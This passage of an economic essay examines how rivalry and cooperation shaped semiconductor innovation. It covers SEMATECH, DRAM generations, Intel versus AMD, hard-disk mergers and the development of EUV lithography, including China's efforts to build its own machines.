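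Much of the benefit went to Japanese companies, which reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 from one generation of DRAM alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concluded that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because it did not apply inside Japan, where computer makers could still buy cheap memory. High prices also encouraged South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover, to enter the market faster. Micron's sales rose sixfold in two years, but none of the American firms that had left DRAM came back.

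### How SEMATECH worked

In 1987 fourteen American companies with about 80 percent of the country's chip-making capacity set up a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. They borrowed the idea in part from Japan's VLSI project. According to *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019), the Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year until 1996, about half the budget, but left the management to the companies. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. About 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were engineers whom the members lent for 6 to 30 months.

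SEMATECH bought manufacturing tools, tested them on its own production line and shared the results with its fourteen member companies, so that they did not each have to run the same tests. It did not design or sell chips. Its early goal was to shrink the lines in a circuit from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

From about 1990, SEMATECH put more of its money into helping American toolmakers build better equipment. Spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half the budget. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing advanced processes to handing out grants. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years.

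SEMATECH also organised meetings where companies agreed on a roadmap, a timetable of the improvements each future process generation would need. A chipmaker can't start a new generation until every tool for it is ready, and a toolmaker gains little by finishing years before the others. A shared timetable lets all of them aim for the same date.

### Did SEMATECH increase research?

A consortium can raise or lower its members' research spending. If companies hold back because competitors will copy their results, a joint commitment should make them spend more, but if they are all doing the same research separately, sharing it should let them spend less.

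*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared SEMATECH members with non-members, using the accounts of 71 companies, six of them members, from 1970 to 1993. After 1988, members' average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual spending, its age and industry-wide changes from year to year, and found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. They took 1.4 percent as a typical figure, which comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

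Their model shows why such a cut is plausible. Suppose the fourteen members are the same size, each pays 1 percent of its sales in dues, and the government matches the total. Each member then gets access to research worth 28 percent of its own sales. To cut its total research spending, including dues, by 1.4 percent of sales, a member has to drop projects of its own worth 2.4 percent of sales. That requires only about a twelfth of SEMATECH's research to replace work the member would otherwise have done itself.

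In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the data behind the estimate and could not reproduce many of the original results. One estimate, published as a cut of 1.04 percent of sales, should have been about 0.01 percent. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample were not directly involved in making or designing chips. After correcting the sample and extending it to 1998, they still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research somewhat, but their results changed a lot with the method and the choice of companies.

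Flamm and Wang also argue that if SEMATECH removed duplicated work, its members could have cut research spending and still learned as much as before. Cheaper research would also raise profits and attract new companies, which would do research of their own. Shared preliminary work could make some private projects worth starting. Spending figures therefore can't show whether SEMATECH produced more knowledge.

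The members' behaviour is better evidence that they found it useful. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 to $300 million through better production. When the federal money ended in 1996, the members kept paying and increased their contributions.

But SEMATECH doesn't explain much of the American industry's recovery. Irwin and Klenow point out that its founding coincided with a fall in the dollar, the trade agreement and a shift in demand from memory to microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. American companies were strongest in microprocessors. Their share of the world chip market rose slightly in 1990 because sales of large, complex chips had grown by 23 percent.

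### Did chips improve faster?

DRAM is a good test because its generations are easy to identify. Each holds four times as much data as the last. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) lists the year each appeared.

| DRAM chip | Year introduced | Years since the last | Competition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit | 1970 | – | American firms lead |
| 4 kilobit | 1973 | 3 | American firms lead |
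| 16 kilobit | 1976 | 3 | Japan's VLSI project begins |
| 64 kilobit | 1979 | 3 | Japan is catching up |
| 256 kilobit | 1982 | 3 | Japan is dominant |
| 1 megabit | 1985 | 3 | Slump; most American firms leave |
| 4 megabit | 1989 | 4 | Price floors in force |
| 16 megabit | 1991 | 2 | Price floors end |

Japan's rise did not change how often new generations of memory chips came out. The capacity of the best memory chip quadrupled every three years, or grew by about 59 percent a year, both when American firms dominated and while Japanese firms were driving them out of the market. The price war did make memory cheaper for buyers.

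Japan may still have made a difference. Sustaining Moore's law took ever more research, and Japanese companies did part of it, so progress might have slowed without them. But American companies might have spent more on research if they had kept their sales, and the dates don't show which would have happened.

The table is also a weak test of Schumpeter's idea that secure profits pay for innovation. The longest gap, four years, includes both the slump and the very profitable period after the agreement, and the shortest gap, two years, came next. The profits of 1988 may have paid for the chip of 1991, or the difference may only reflect rounding to whole years, since the two gaps still average three.

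New manufacturing processes did start arriving faster later, in the 1990s, when the interval between generations fell from about three years to about two. Intel introduced its 0.35-micron process in 1995, 0.25 microns in 1997, 0.18 microns in 1999 and 0.13 microns in 2001. If each generation doubles density, the shorter interval raises density growth from 26 to 41 percent a year. By Bloom and colleagues' equation, that would take about 50 percent more research effort immediately, or more progress from the same effort.

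The economist Dale Jorgenson attributed the shorter cycle to stronger competition among chipmakers. If he was right, Japan was probably not the main source of that competition, because its challenge was already fading. The market research firm VLSI Research (2012) describes Japanese memory makers in the early 1990s as short of money, with old bonds to repay and their banks in trouble. The yen had strengthened from an average of 245 to the dollar in 1975–85 to 119 in 1990–95, which made Japanese exports more expensive, and by 1993 Korean factories had higher yields (the share of chips that work) than Japanese ones. Some of the speed-up could still be a delayed response to Japan, since a new process takes years to develop, but Korean competition fits the dates better, at least for memory.

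The roadmap's timing also fits. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a long-range plan, one of whose main aims was to shorten the time between new technologies. By then most of the money was going to toolmakers, whose products set the pace of improvement. In Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, microprocessors improve because their makers keep buying better equipment, which suggests that toolmakers may have helped cause the acceleration. But the companies writing the roadmap knew their own plans, so it may partly have recorded a speed-up that was coming anyway. There is also no good comparison group, because toolmakers could sell the same machines to foreign chipmakers.

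Demand for personal computers gave companies a reason to move quickly and the money to do it. Intel's revenue grew by 29 percent in 1990, which took it from eighth to fifth among the world's chipmakers. A smaller manufacturing process let Intel make faster processors, which it could sell at high prices. Makimoto, a veteran of the Japanese chip industry, says that PCs drove the market in the 1990s and that Japanese manufacturers missed the opportunity.

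These explanations are compatible. Most likely, PC sales paid for the faster schedule and the roadmap helped dozens of companies keep to it. Japan's part was mostly indirect. American companies would probably not have formed SEMATECH without the Japanese threat, so rivalry with Japan may have sped up chip development by making American competitors cooperate.

### How far the comparison with China goes

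Japan's example supports some expectations about China. A new competitor with patient investors can take over the market for a standard product and make it cheaper without making the most advanced technology improve faster. Established companies may respond by switching to a more profitable product, as American firms did when they left memory for microprocessors. Restrictions on one country can also help a third, as the 1986 US–Japan semiconductor agreement helped South Korea.

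The comparison between Japan and China is weakest on access to foreign technology. Japan was an American ally, and its companies licensed American technology throughout the 1960s and 1970s. The two governments fought over prices and market share, but their companies still traded chips and formed joint ventures. American export controls, by contrast, are meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China.

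Irwin and Klenow's formula gives a rough idea of how much such a separation could raise a company's costs. Suppose a company makes 10 of every 100 units produced worldwide, and other firms in its country make another 10. Its experience is then equivalent to making about 38 units, with foreign production contributing 26. If it could learn nothing from abroad, it would have only a third as much experience, and its unit costs would be about 40 percent higher. This is only an illustration, because the estimates come from DRAM makers in an open market, and Irwin and Klenow could not tell how knowledge passed between firms. Some knowledge might still reach the company through published research or engineers who change jobs.

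Japan also reached the frontier of chipmaking within about five years of starting the VLSI project, so its research soon produced techniques that were new to the world. A country that has to recreate tools it can't buy will spend much of its research budget on catching up instead.

METI found that listed Chinese chip companies received direct government subsidies worth 1.3 to 4.1 percent of their sales from 2009 to 2017, several times Japan's share, even without counting China's state investment funds. It also contrasts recent results in China with those of the five Japanese companies, which earned more than 6 percent a year on their assets after the VLSI project. The Japanese companies could therefore pay for most of their research out of chip sales, and they cut back when those sales became less profitable. With more state support, Chinese companies may keep spending through losses that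 would have stopped a Japanese company.

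## Intel and AMD: does a rival speed up innovation?

The Japanese episode doesn't show how quickly American companies would have improved their chips without a challenger. Economists have tried to answer the same question for PC processors by modelling what Intel would have done without AMD, its only serious rival. In the best-known model, Intel alone would have improved its processors slightly faster but charged much higher prices.

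### Two opposite effects

When two companies sell equally good chips, they undercut each other until neither earns much, so either would gain a lot by making a better chip. Fiercer price competition makes that gain larger, so both companies do more research. Economists call this the escape-competition effect.

If one of them has fallen behind, the most it can hope for soon is to catch up. Catching up is worth little if evenly matched companies compete away their profits, so fiercer competition gives it less reason to do research. This is a version of Schumpeter's argument that companies innovate for the profits that follow.

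Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, put both effects into one model and tested it on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern known as the inverted U. The peak came near the middle of the sample, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5 percent of sales.

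Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and rulings by competition authorities. The curve looked much the same. It also had a similar shape when they measured research spending instead of patents, but too few companies reported their spending for that result to be statistically significant.

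Their model produces an inverted U only under certain conditions. Two equations give the amount of research that companies do:

level company: n = √(h² + 2cP) − h

lagging company: m = √(h² + n² + 2P) − h − n

Here P is the profit of a company that is ahead, and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, without doing research. The strength of competition, c, runs from 0.5, when level companies collude fully, to 1, when they compete away all their profits. As c rises, n rises and m falls. The effect on the whole industry depends on how often the two companies are level, and therefore on how easy copying is. The table applies the model to three cases, with innovation under full collusion set to 100.

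| Share of catching up that comes from copying | Full collusion (c = 0.5) | Some competition (c = 0.7) | Full competition (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| About half | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| About 80% | 100 | 114 | 125 |

If the company that is behind can't copy the leader, one company is ahead most of the time and competition mainly discourages the other. If copying is easy, the companies are level much more often and race to get ahead. The inverted U appears only between these two cases, and in this example it is very shallow.

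The model also assumes that a leader does no research, because as soon as it improved its technology, its rival would copy the previous version. But Intel kept improving its chips even though it was usually ahead of AMD. Many economists also distrust comparisons across industries because the number of competitors in an industry results from what companies did earlier, as *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) explains. These economists increasingly prefer detailed models of a single industry.

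### What Intel would have done alone

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) built such a model using quarterly data on PC processors from 1993 to 2004. Intel and AMD together made 95 percent of these chips. Speed tests measure progress in processors directly, and performance doubled about every seven quarters. AMD spent about a quarter as much on research as Intel, yet from 1999 its chips were often as good and sometimes better.

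Processors hardly wear out, so most customers already own one. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases were replacements. So even a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold, and it can keep selling only if its new chips improve enough to make people upgrade.

In the model, each company sets a price and a research budget every quarter. Research either makes its chip 20 percent better or doesn't improve it at all, and a bigger budget makes success more likely. A company that is behind gets more from each research dollar because it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better and cheaper. The companies know that someone who buys today probably won't buy again for several years, which gives them a reason to keep prices high.

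Goettler and Gordon chose the model's seven main parameters so that the simulated market resembled the real one in 15 respects, including average prices, research budgets and how often Intel led. They then simulated the market without AMD, and again with AMD replaced by a second company identical to Intel.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two identical Intels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the best chip improves | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
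| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $652 million |

Without AMD, the best processor would have improved 4.2 percent faster. Buyers would still have lost about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been roughly 50 percent higher. A stronger rival than AMD would have slowed Intel's innovation further, since price competition would have left less profit to reward research.

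The difference in the pace of innovation is small. Performance would have doubled every 18.3 months instead of every 19. After ten years, Intel's best chip would have been 20 percent faster, a lead of about five months.

Twice the research spending produces surprisingly little extra improvement, partly because companies in the model can take at most one 20 percent step per quarter, however much they spend. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, by contrast, doubling research effort at first doubles the rate of improvement. If Goettler and Gordon had allowed larger steps, the monopolist's extra research might have made more difference.

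The result also depends on chips being durable. When Goettler and Gordon modeled the companies as ignoring how today's sales affect tomorrow's demand, innovation was slightly faster with both Intel and AMD in the market than with Intel alone.

They also used the model to study a legal dispute. In 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims that it had shut AMD out by rewarding PC makers for using only Intel chips. In the simulations, innovation was fastest when Intel had half the market to itself. Buyers did best when it had 40 percent to itself, but only slightly better than under open competition.

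The monopoly figures all come from the model, because AMD was competing throughout the period. A statistical test rejected the model's fit to the data, which Goettler and Gordon consider typical for simplified models of this kind. They also assumed that chipmaking equipment would have improved at the same rate without AMD. If losing AMD had slowed that improvement, Intel would have suffered too. The study is much stronger evidence that AMD lowered prices than that AMD slowed innovation.

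### When a rival helps, and whether AI chips qualify

In the same model, competition can speed up innovation. If buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, a company that overtakes its rival wins many profitable customers, and two companies innovate faster than one. PC buyers cared far too little about quality relative to price for this to happen. Goettler and Gordon estimated that buyers would pay only about $51 more for a 20 percent faster processor that they would use for four years.

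Rapid market growth has a similar effect. A monopolist does less research because it can sell to first-time buyers without improving on a chip they already own, while competing companies have more new customers to win. Innovation also depends on how much companies learn from each other. If a laggard learns nothing from the leader, it eventually gives up and the leader puts in less effort, but if it learns a great deal, the leader gains little by moving ahead. Two equal companies innovate 11 percent faster than a monopolist when they learn 40 percent as much from each other as Goettler and Gordon estimated for Intel and AMD.

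The market for AI accelerators clearly meets the growth condition. Sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, so each year's chips provide 1.5 times as much computing power as all earlier chips combined, and old chips compete only weakly with new ones. Most of the growth comes from existing customers rather than first-time buyers, but the effect should be similar because these customers are adding chips, not just replacing them.

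It is less clear that these buyers are insensitive to price. A company whose data centre has limited electricity will pay a lot for a chip that does more computation per unit of electricity. But the largest customers buy huge numbers of chips and can work out what each computation costs them. Google and others design their own chips partly to avoid paying Nvidia's margins.

The model in which a monopoly speeds up innovation in PC processors probably implies that competition would speed it up in AI chips, at least while the boom lasts. If sales stopped growing, the accelerators already in data centres would become serious competition for new ones, as old PCs were for Intel's new processors. This is only a rough guess, because the model's numbers describe purchases of home and office computers.

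### Intel's delays and AMD's return

AMD fell behind in the years after Goettler and Gordon's data end, and by the mid-2010s Intel had little competition in fast processors. Their model implies that Intel should then have innovated slightly faster, but Intel instead had the longest delays in its history.

Intel had planned to sell chips made with its 14 nm process in 2013, but too many of them were faulty, according to AnandTech's *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake and Core i3-8121U Deep Dive Review*. The next generation, 10 nm, was due in 2016, but in July 2015 Intel postponed it to 2017. eWeek's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* reports that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, still expected to keep "roughly the same leadership position". In April 2018 he postponed volume production to 2019.

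Meanwhile, Intel kept refining its 14 nm chips. According to Digital Trends, Intel said their performance had improved by 70 percent "over the last few years". Even if that took only four years, it is about 14 percent a year. In Goettler and Gordon's data, Intel's best chip had improved by about 10 percent a quarter.

AMD became competitive again in March 2017 with a new family of processors called Ryzen. The best of them had eight cores (separate processors on one chip) and cost $499, while Intel's eight-core desktop chip cost more than $1,000. Seven months later, Intel raised its main desktop line from four cores to six at nearly the same price. Intel had been selling eight-core desktop processors since 2014, so the first effect of competition was to bring existing technology to ordinary buyers.

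AMD then helped to advance the state of the art as well. In 2019 it began selling processors made with TSMC's 7 nm process, and its largest server chip went from 32 cores to 64. Intel's standard server chips had at most 28.

By the second quarter of 2026, AMD had a record 30.7 percent of the market for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. Intel's 69.3 percent was its lowest share since 1995, according to Lee (2026) in *Intel x86 share drops below 70% as AMD reaches a record high*. In the following quarter, Intel took five points of desktop share from AMD, as Amir (2026) reports in *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time*, but AMD's share of server processors rose to 35.5 percent.

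AMD used to compete mainly on low prices, but its customers now pay for better chips. Between 1993 and 2004, its average processor sold for $100 and Intel's for $220. In early 2026, AMD earned 46.2 percent of the revenue from x86 server processors on about a third of the units, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, so its average server chip cost about 70 percent more than Intel's. The prices of whole computers depend on much besides the processor. Desktop processor shipments fell by more than 20 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* attributes partly to higher PC prices and a shortage of graphics chips.

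It is tempting to conclude that Intel grew complacent without a rival and that AMD woke it up. The response in 2017 does fit this story, because Intel could have offered more cores for less money earlier and did so only when it had to. (A new processor takes years to design, so Intel must have started work on the six-core chip before Ryzen went on sale, but it could still choose the price and the launch date.)

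Complacency explains the manufacturing delays less well. Intel had set out to make 10 nm chips 2.7 times as dense as the previous generation, well above the usual doubling, and Krzanich admitted that the company "bit off a little too much", as SlashGear's *Intel 10nm Roadblock Delays Cannon Lake Again* reports. A complacent company would more likely have chosen an easier target. Competition did not fix the problem quickly either, since 10 nm production slipped again a year after Ryzen appeared.

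AMD also relied on TSMC to overtake Intel, because it owned no factories by then. TSMC had paid for its 7 nm process largely by making phone chips. Intel's real rival in manufacturing was therefore TSMC, which sold no processors of its own and would have caught up with Intel even if AMD had gone bankrupt. In the same years, transistors became harder to shrink and people kept their PCs for longer. No comparable company went through these changes without a challenger, so the sequence suggests that rivalry helped but can't show how much.

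### Mergers among hard-disk makers

The hard-disk industry offers evidence that Intel and AMD do not, because its number of competitors fell from about a dozen in 1996 to three twenty years later. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled this period, letting each company choose whether to innovate, buy a rival, leave the market or carry on as before. The incentive to innovate rose as competitors were added, then levelled off at four or five companies, according to their summary for an LSE blog.

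They then asked what would have happened under different merger rules. In practice, American regulators blocked high-tech mergers once only three companies remained. The slides of Igami and Uetake (2019) give 48.8 innovations for the whole industry under that rule. Allowing mergers all the way to a monopoly would have produced 45.5, or 7 percent fewer. Blocking mergers once five companies remained would have produced 49.9, a gain of only 2 percent, partly because weak companies that aren't allowed to merge can still go bankrupt.

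The count includes every company's improvements, and much of the difference came from lagging companies catching up. The average level of the best technology was nearly the same, at 13.73 on the model's scale under the actual rule and 13.62 when mergers were unrestricted.

Igami and Uetake's results seem to contradict Goettler and Gordon's, but the two models differ in how they treat the products people already own. In the hard-disk model, sales depend on current prices and on how many PCs people are buying, not on the disks they already have, so the model leaves out the pressure that kept Intel improving its chips without a rival in Goettler and Gordon's model. This may be reasonable, since people rarely replace a PC just to get a better disk. In both models, removing competition changes the rate of innovation by less than a tenth.

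Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, point out that Igami and Uetake infer innovation from production costs, which they in turn infer from market shares, so their study concerns cheaper manufacturing more than better disks. Bennato and colleagues looked at what disk makers did after mergers reduced their number from five to three in 2012. Research spending rose and patenting fell, which they think mostly reflects less duplication and fewer patents taken out to block rivals. Seagate and Toshiba introduced more new models, while Western Digital introduced fewer, perhaps because regulators made it run the business it had bought from Hitachi separately for several years.

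These mergers may have slowed the fall in storage prices after the 2011 floods, as Gwern suggested, but not by reducing research spending.

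## Lithography: progress with one supplier

Hard-disk makers merged until only three were left, but the most advanced kind of lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light, has only one supplier. The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine that chipmakers use in production, and all the leading chipmakers depend on them. Lithography has still improved, which suggests that improvement doesn't require competition between suppliers. EUV reached volume production 13 years later than an ASML executive once predicted, but the first five years of that delay came before the last competitor gave up.

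### How an EUV machine prints a circuit

To print one layer of a chip, a chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects the circuit pattern onto it from a plate called a mask. The light changes the chemical where it lands, so the chipmaker can wash part of the chemical away and etch the surface underneath. A finished chip takes dozens of these rounds.

Light with a shorter wavelength blurs less and can print finer details. When ASML started in 1984, the industry used mercury lamps with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on the company's website. Lasers later brought this down to 193 nanometres, in the deep ultraviolet (DUV) range. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that.

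This light is very difficult to produce. The machine releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 0.03 millimetres wide, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, which gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb that light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which is itself a patterned mirror, and then project a smaller image of the pattern onto the wafer. With a 250-watt light source, a machine can print about 125 wafers an hour.

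Chipmakers managed without EUV for years by finding ways to print finer patterns with DUV. Immersion machines keep water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print smaller patterns, and splitting one chip layer into several exposures makes the patterns smaller still. TSMC began making 7 nm chips this way in 2018. But VerWey (2024) reports ASML's estimate, in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV and only nine with EUV. On those figures, EUV saves money even if each step costs three and a half times as much, and fewer steps leave fewer chances for a fault.

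TSMC used EUV for its 5 nm generation in 2020. SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker that can't buy EUV machines, has been trying to make 5 nm chips without them. Too few of its chips seem to work for this to be viable, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

### From weapons laboratories to an industry consortium

Few people believed in EUV at first. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, told a conference that he had projected an image with EUV light, and the audience doubted him. Bell Labs proposed similar work to the US government that year. The reviewers were scathing and predicted that nobody would ever need such small features on a silicon chip.

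The American research continued at national laboratories that worked on nuclear weapons and laser fusion. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, trace this work to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore led the United States to fund some of the early work, although the purpose was to stop missiles rather than to build better computers.

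Government money became scarce in the 1990s. Intel had already approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992, and when the Department of Energy ended its programme, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 Intel formed a consortium, EUV LLC, with its competitor AMD and with Motorola. The members agreed to cover the full cost of EUV work at three national laboratories, $250 million over three years, in return for rights to the inventions. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that other American companies could join for at least $5 million. The programme eventually ran for six years (Gwyn and Wurm, *EUV LLC*, 2008) and built a working prototype.

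In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV, the method the consortium was backing, fourth among the candidates to replace DUV, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. IBM and Canon had invested in X-rays and Nikon in electron beams, and ASML had an electron-beam venture until 2001. None of those three methods was used to mass-produce leading chips. Competition between methods was useful at this stage, because the industry would have lost years if it had put all its money into one of the task force's top three.

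### How Nikon and Canon dropped out

ASML was not an obvious winner either. Its long-time technology chief, Martin van den Brink, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (2024) that the company almost went bankrupt several times before the 1990s. In early 1998 Nikon had 50 percent of the world market for lithography machines, Canon 29 percent, ASML 10 percent, and American companies together less than 10 percent.

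EUV LLC wanted to license its technology to the best toolmakers and was negotiating with Nikon. Critics in the United States objected that Nikon could use research from American laboratories to finish off the American lithography industry. The consortium's members replied that they were paying for the research and should be free to choose their suppliers. The government stopped them from licensing the technology to Japanese companies. ASML was more acceptable because both American and Japanese chipmakers saw the Netherlands as neutral. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build a factory in the United States, buy 55 percent of its EUV components from American suppliers and share the results of its European research.

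The restriction didn't save the American toolmakers. In 2001 ASML bought the last American supplier, Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, and became the world's largest lithography company.

A former head of EUV LLC, whom VerWey quotes, later wrote that shutting out Japanese suppliers had "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment" for EUV. Their exclusion is probably only part of the explanation. Japan had its own government-funded EUV programme from 1998, and Nikon and Canon kept working on EUV for another decade. In 2007 Nikon was preparing to ship its first two EUV machines, one of them to Intel. But both companies had spent years on the methods that failed, and development kept getting more expensive. In 2001 toolmakers were taking orders for EUV machines at $15 million to $20 million each. The first pre-production model, which ASML delivered in 2010, cost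 $120 million. Canon quit in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

Even if Washington had let Nikon in, the market might have been too small for two suppliers. As late as 2022, ASML was making only about 40 EUV machines a year, and a second company would have had to recover billions in research costs from a share of those sales.

ASML also benefited from buying parts from specialists. Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and much of their hardware, which ASML could not afford to do, as the newsletter writer Winston explains. About 5,000 suppliers now contribute to an EUV machine, and ASML makes only around 15 percent of it. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers. This network spread the research over many companies, but it now makes entry harder, because a competitor would have to replace the suppliers as well as ASML. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes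 the mirrors, and that subsidiary works only for ASML. In 2013 ASML also bought Cymer, the Californian company that developed its light source.

### Thirteen years late

EUV LLC had hoped for a factory-ready machine in 2004, and Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, had predicted volume production in 2006. ASML shipped its first prototypes that year. Researchers in New York State used one to make the first test chips in 2008, and Samsung and TSMC released the first commercial products made with EUV in 2019.

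The light source caused much of EUV's delay. It had to reach 250 watts, and for years ASML missed the targets it had given its customers. DUV also kept improving, which made EUV less urgent. At a conference in 2005, one speaker predicted that nobody would ever make money printing wafers with EUV.

World chip sales fell by 32 percent after the dot-com crash of 2001, and most companies had less to spend on research. Intel could keep paying because its PC business was still very profitable. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV, and it put another $20 million into Cymer. This fits Schumpeter's argument that secure profits pay for innovation. But Intel also used those profits to keep a second company developing EUV tools, so it evidently thought competition between toolmakers was worth paying for.

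By 2012 ASML was the only company still developing EUV machines, and it was short of money. Its three biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to invest. Most of their money never went into research, although people often describe the deal as a payment of several billion dollars for EUV. They paid €3.85 billion for 23 percent of ASML's shares, and ASML passed all of that on to its other shareholders (ASML, 2012). They committed a separate €1.38 billion to research over five years. Intel's part of this included €553 million for tools to handle larger, 450 mm wafers (ASML, 2012), which the industry never adopted. That left at most €830 million for EUV, or about €165 million a year.

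The shares may still have made the deal more attractive, because a chipmaker that owns part of its only supplier gets back some of the high prices it pays. But the shares carried votes only in unusual circumstances, so they gave Intel no control over who could buy the machines.

### Did rivalry or pooling produce EUV?

Chipmakers wanted EUV because they were competing, and none could let its rivals be the only ones printing smaller transistors. By 2018 ASML's customers were spending billions on factories for machines that had only just become productive enough. TSMC and Samsung, which compete to make chips for other companies, were the first to use them. On this reading, Bostrom's forecast holds with a small change: competition among the toolmaker's customers is enough, even if the toolmaker has no rival.

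The terms of the funding suggest that Intel paid because the machine might otherwise have come much later or not at all, and not only to beat its competitors. When Intel invested in 2012, ASML's chief executive said the results would be available to every chipmaker "with no restrictions", so Intel's competitors could buy the machine too. Intel was large enough to gain even if others also gained. The research also depended on shared knowledge. American, European and Japanese researchers met at a joint workshop every year from 1999, and the American and European programmes merged much of their work.

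Pooling explains the development of EUV better than rivalry does. Intel was its most committed backer for twenty years, and for much of that time it had only one serious competitor in PC processors. Rivalry better explains the last step, adoption, because TSMC and Samsung had to buy the expensive machines quickly once they worked. Intel, which had paid the most, was not the first to use them. It is hard to conclude more than this, because nobody can observe what a purely competitive or purely cooperative industry would have done with the same physics.

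EUV also shows that national rivalry can both help and hinder research. Fear of the Soviet Union and Japan made American officials and companies willing to pay for research, but fear of Japan also shut out the two companies that sold most of the world's lithography machines.

### China's older-generation machines

The United States and the Netherlands have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. China has responded by trying to build its own lithography industry, but its efforts began long before 2019 and have had little success. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 with state support to make DUV machines. It built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold almost none of these machines. It has succeeded commercially with simpler machines for packaging chips after they leave the factory.

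Chinese chipmakers had little reason to help Chinese toolmakers. A toolmaker improves its machines by running them on thousands of real wafers, and a factory that agrees to this loses output. As long as SMIC could buy from ASML, which has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines, it was better off doing so. Export controls changed that, and the state now has the money and authority to push factories into testing Chinese tools. The third phase of its main chip investment fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its stated targets.

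Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, is coordinating this work. It invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. SMIC and Huawei are testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai toolmaker.

In July 2026 a state-owned company called Aishengna began producing immersion machines, a source told Reuters (Potkin, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna has about $1 billion in registered capital and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

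Potkin's source also said that the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Zeiss made the projection lenses in the Yuliangsheng machine, although the company says that ASML is its only customer for lithography optics. The lenses probably came second-hand, and if so, Yuliangsheng can't build many machines until someone in China learns to make equivalent lenses.

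### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret government laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip when Reuters published the article.

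The government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The main weakness is the mirrors, because the team can't get any as good as Zeiss's. It has salvaged parts from old ASML machines, bought others through intermediaries, and used components from Nikon and Canon. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) describes the achievement more cautiously, as a prototype light source.

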